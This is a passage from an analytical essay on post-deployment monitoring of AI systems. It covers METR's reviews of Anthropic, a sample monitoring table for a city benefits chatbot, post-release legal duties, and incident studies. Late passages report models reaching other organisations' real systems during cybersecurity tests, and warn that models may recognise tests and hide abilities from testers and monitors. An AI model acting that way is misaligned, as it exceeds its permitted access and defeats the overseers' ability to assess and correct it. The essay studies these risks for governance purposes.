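METR had much more access to internal data for the section on automated research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Five days later, in an amended securities filing, Anthropic said it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It based this on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, not on observations of current models. The timing does not show that the review caused the announcement.

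According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the reviewers had found most informative, because that evidence could help other developers move faster. METR's findings depended on the redacted evidence, and METR could disclose that they did. Readers can see METR's conclusions and a list of what is missing, but they cannot repeat the reasoning.

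Access for outside evaluators has improved. In October, Anthropic began giving six METR staff company hardware, workspace, and nearly the same access to internal tools as its own risk team has, according to a Japanese news report by Kanehiro Akinai (2026). The company cannot veto their published risk analysis.

These reviews are more useful than a simple yes or no. If the risk is low because a model is weak, it may not stay low with the next model, whereas good safeguards might last longer. Anthropic acknowledges in its August report, which covers models up to 15 July, that abilities could change suddenly with scale. Outsiders should therefore reassess whenever a developer trains a much stronger model, as well as at fixed dates. A fixed schedule makes more sense for emotional reliance, which depends more on users than on the model's abilities.

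### An assessment written to be revised

In *Dynamic Documentation for AI Systems*, Mehta, Rogers and Gilbert (2023) argue that most AI documentation describes a system at a single moment, and that the environmental statements they use as a model often became justifications for a project. They prefer Reward Reports, in which designers write down what they expect of the system, compare this with its performance after release, and log every change. They admit that these reports do not yet track key figures over time.

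Such a document can be short. Suppose a city plans a chatbot to answer residents' questions about housing benefit and draft replies for caseworkers. The numbers below are invented, and a real city would take them from a pilot.

| Assumption | Indicator | Threshold | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Residents ask about rules, and under 2% of conversations involve a personal crisis | Share of crisis conversations in a weekly sample of 10,000 | Above 4% for two weeks | Route these conversations to staff within a day, then test the chatbot on 2,000 similar ones |
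| Caseworkers check the drafts and catch about 90% of errors | Errors caught in 50 old cases with a planted mistake, each month | 40 or fewer | Repeat the test within a week, and stop the drafting feature for that team if it fails again |
| Residents use the chatbot for their own claims | Share of questions from accounts that ask more than 50 a week | Above 10% | Limit these accounts and find out who runs them |

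Each row covers a different way people could come to see the chatbot as something else: a counsellor, the authority on a case, or a free tool for landlords and paid advisers. The city only has to state its assumptions and how it would find out if they were wrong, without predicting which of these will happen.

The second row shows why the first action should be to repeat the test, which takes little effort and prevents the city from switching off a useful feature because of a false alarm. If caseworkers catch 90% of errors, they would still catch 40 or fewer in a monthly test about 2.5% of the time. Over a year, the chance of at least one false alarm is about one in four. If their catch rate had dropped to 70%, a single monthly test would detect the drop 96% of the time.

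The city should also name an official who must act. It should keep the old assumption on file after revising it, or the document will always seem to have been right. The table would still miss a harm outside its three rows, so the city also needs a complaints line and an annual review by someone who did not write the table.

### What the law requires after release

| Rule | Who must act | Duty after release | Applies from |
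|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 72 and 73 | Providers of high-risk systems; deployers must also report incidents | Monitor performance, and report serious incidents to national authorities | 2 December 2027 for uses such as credit scoring |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | Report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office | 2 August 2025 |
| California, SB 53 | Frontier developers | Report critical safety incidents within 15 days | January 2026 |
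| New York, RAISE Act | Frontier developers with over $500 million in annual revenue | Report critical safety incidents within 72 hours | 1 January 2027 |

A provider has nothing to monitor under Article 72 until the high-risk rules cover its system, so the first date reflects the Digital Omnibus's postponement of those rules. The state deadlines come from *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026).

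Providers of general-purpose models can show that they comply with the AI Act by signing the EU's code of practice, which commits them to monitoring after release (Measure 3.5). Neither the code nor Article 72 specifies how to analyse the monitoring data, according to the incident-monitoring framework, so two companies could follow the same rule and produce figures that aren't comparable. The AI Act also doesn't require officials to combine incident reports from different parts of the EU system or to publish them.

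The state laws cover only catastrophic-scale harms, security breaches and loss of control over a model, so neither law would apply if a million people slowly became dependent on a chatbot. The Digital Services Act's yearly assessment, which now applies to ChatGPT, comes closest to requiring a company to watch for such dependence.

### What developers do in practice

Stelling and colleagues scored twelve companies against 65 criteria, drawn partly from aviation and nuclear power. Overall scores ranged from 8% to 34%, with a median of 18%. Nine companies scored 10% or less on whether they had a process for discovering new types of risk after release. Meta did better, with periodic workshops on new threats and a commitment to design tests for those it finds.

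The scores measure what companies promise in one type of document, so a company with good unpublished practices would score badly. The frameworks also address catastrophic risks, so even a high score would not mean that anyone was tracking emotional reliance.

In *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance*, Mumtaz, Noor and Mumtaz (2026) used software to search reports of 480 incidents in the AI Incident Database for signs that the organisations had met legal or voluntary duties. In 77.1% of cases they found no evidence of the monitoring described in Article 72. Outsiders, such as journalists, users and researchers, detected 456 of the incidents, and the organisations themselves discovered only 24.

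These incidents do not show that companies broke the law, since some date from 2020, before the AI Act existed, and a news report may not mention monitoring that took place. Companies also have little reason to publicise problems they catch and fix themselves, so the share they detect is probably higher than 5%.

The software found at least partial compliance with Article 72 in 21 of the 24 incidents that organisations detected themselves and in about 24 of the other 456. This difference is partly true by definition, because the software used the way an incident came to light as one sign of monitoring. Mumtaz and colleagues add that well-run organisations may be better at both detecting incidents and complying with the article.

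Williams and Scurrell cite a finding that, even in the regulated health sector, only 9% of AI tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration had a plan for surveillance after deployment.

### Objections

All these methods rely on observing what happens to people, who may not know that they are part of a test. An ordinary release exposes more people and gives the developer less information, but that doesn't give the people in a test a choice. The developer could start with adults who have agreed to take part, tell them what it is measuring, and offer an easy way to report harm. These first users would be less typical, so the developer would have to accept a poorer forecast to treat people more fairly. Welfare applicants can't refuse as freely, so a pilot involving them needs a person to check every decision, as Amsterdam's pilot had.

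Developers also hold the data, so a regulator may have to rely on a company's word that no threshold has been crossed. The METR redactions show how much can stay hidden even when reviewers have inside access. A company could publish how it defines an emotional conversation, what share of conversations it expected to be emotional, and when that share passed its limit, while revealing little to its competitors. Outside researchers could then at least see whether the company acted.

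Monitoring can miss incidents outside the records it covers. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its models had gained access to other organisations' real systems in three incidents during cybersecurity tests. It had searched about 141,000 transcripts, or records of what the models did. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that this search missed a set of transcripts that also involved internet access. Staff came across them in August while collecting material for an outside review by METR, and found a fourth incident, so the review helped before it began. The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no other incidents as serious.

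The hardest objection to adapting after release is that people come to depend on a system while its developer is still learning about it. OpenAI's first attempt to withdraw GPT-4o failed for this reason. If 0.15% of users become attached, removing a chatbot with 10 million weekly users would hurt 15,000 people, and removing one of ChatGPT's size would hurt more than a million. Thresholds for action therefore have to be low enough to trigger while few people are attached, even if that causes some false alarms.

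Developers can also prepare users for a system's retirement by announcing the date at launch and letting people try the replacement while the old version still runs. OpenAI announced its second withdrawal in advance and carried it out. Preparation softens the loss but does not remove it, and the developer still learns through a process that hurts anyone who became attached in the meantime.

### Harms that leave no time to learn

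Learning by release makes sense only if the first harms are tolerable and the developer would notice them soon enough to prevent more. Stelling and colleagues explain why the most serious AI risks do not meet these conditions. Aviation and nuclear power became safer partly because people learned from accidents, but an AI-assisted biological weapon or the loss of control over an autonomous system could do irreversible damage the first time. Models may also become dangerous faster than developers can build safeguards, and an advanced model might hide its abilities from testers. Anthropic's August report lists a related limitation, that its models may recognise tests more often than the company believes. Monitoring cannot replace assessment here, because a model that can hide its abilities from testers may also be able to hide them from a monitor.

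Publishing a model's weights belongs in the same group whatever the model can do, because the developer can't act on what it learns afterwards.

Some harms are irreversible for the person concerned but not for society. A suicide cannot be undone, and a sexualised photograph that has spread online is almost impossible to recall. Regulators can learn from such cases, but developers should not wait for them to happen. Developers can test how a chatbot responds to suicidal users, even though they can't know in advance how many will turn to it, and whether an image editor will undress a stranger. For harms this grave, they should reduce the rate of harmful responses before release, even if they expect only a tiny share of users to be affected.

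*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) reports that frameworks for anticipating misuse remain immature and that most organisations do not systematically list the ways people could misuse their systems. A developer that is unsure about an ordinary risk can release the system to a few people and watch what happens, but if the risk is that someone could use the system to build a biological weapon, the same uncertainty is a reason to hold it back.
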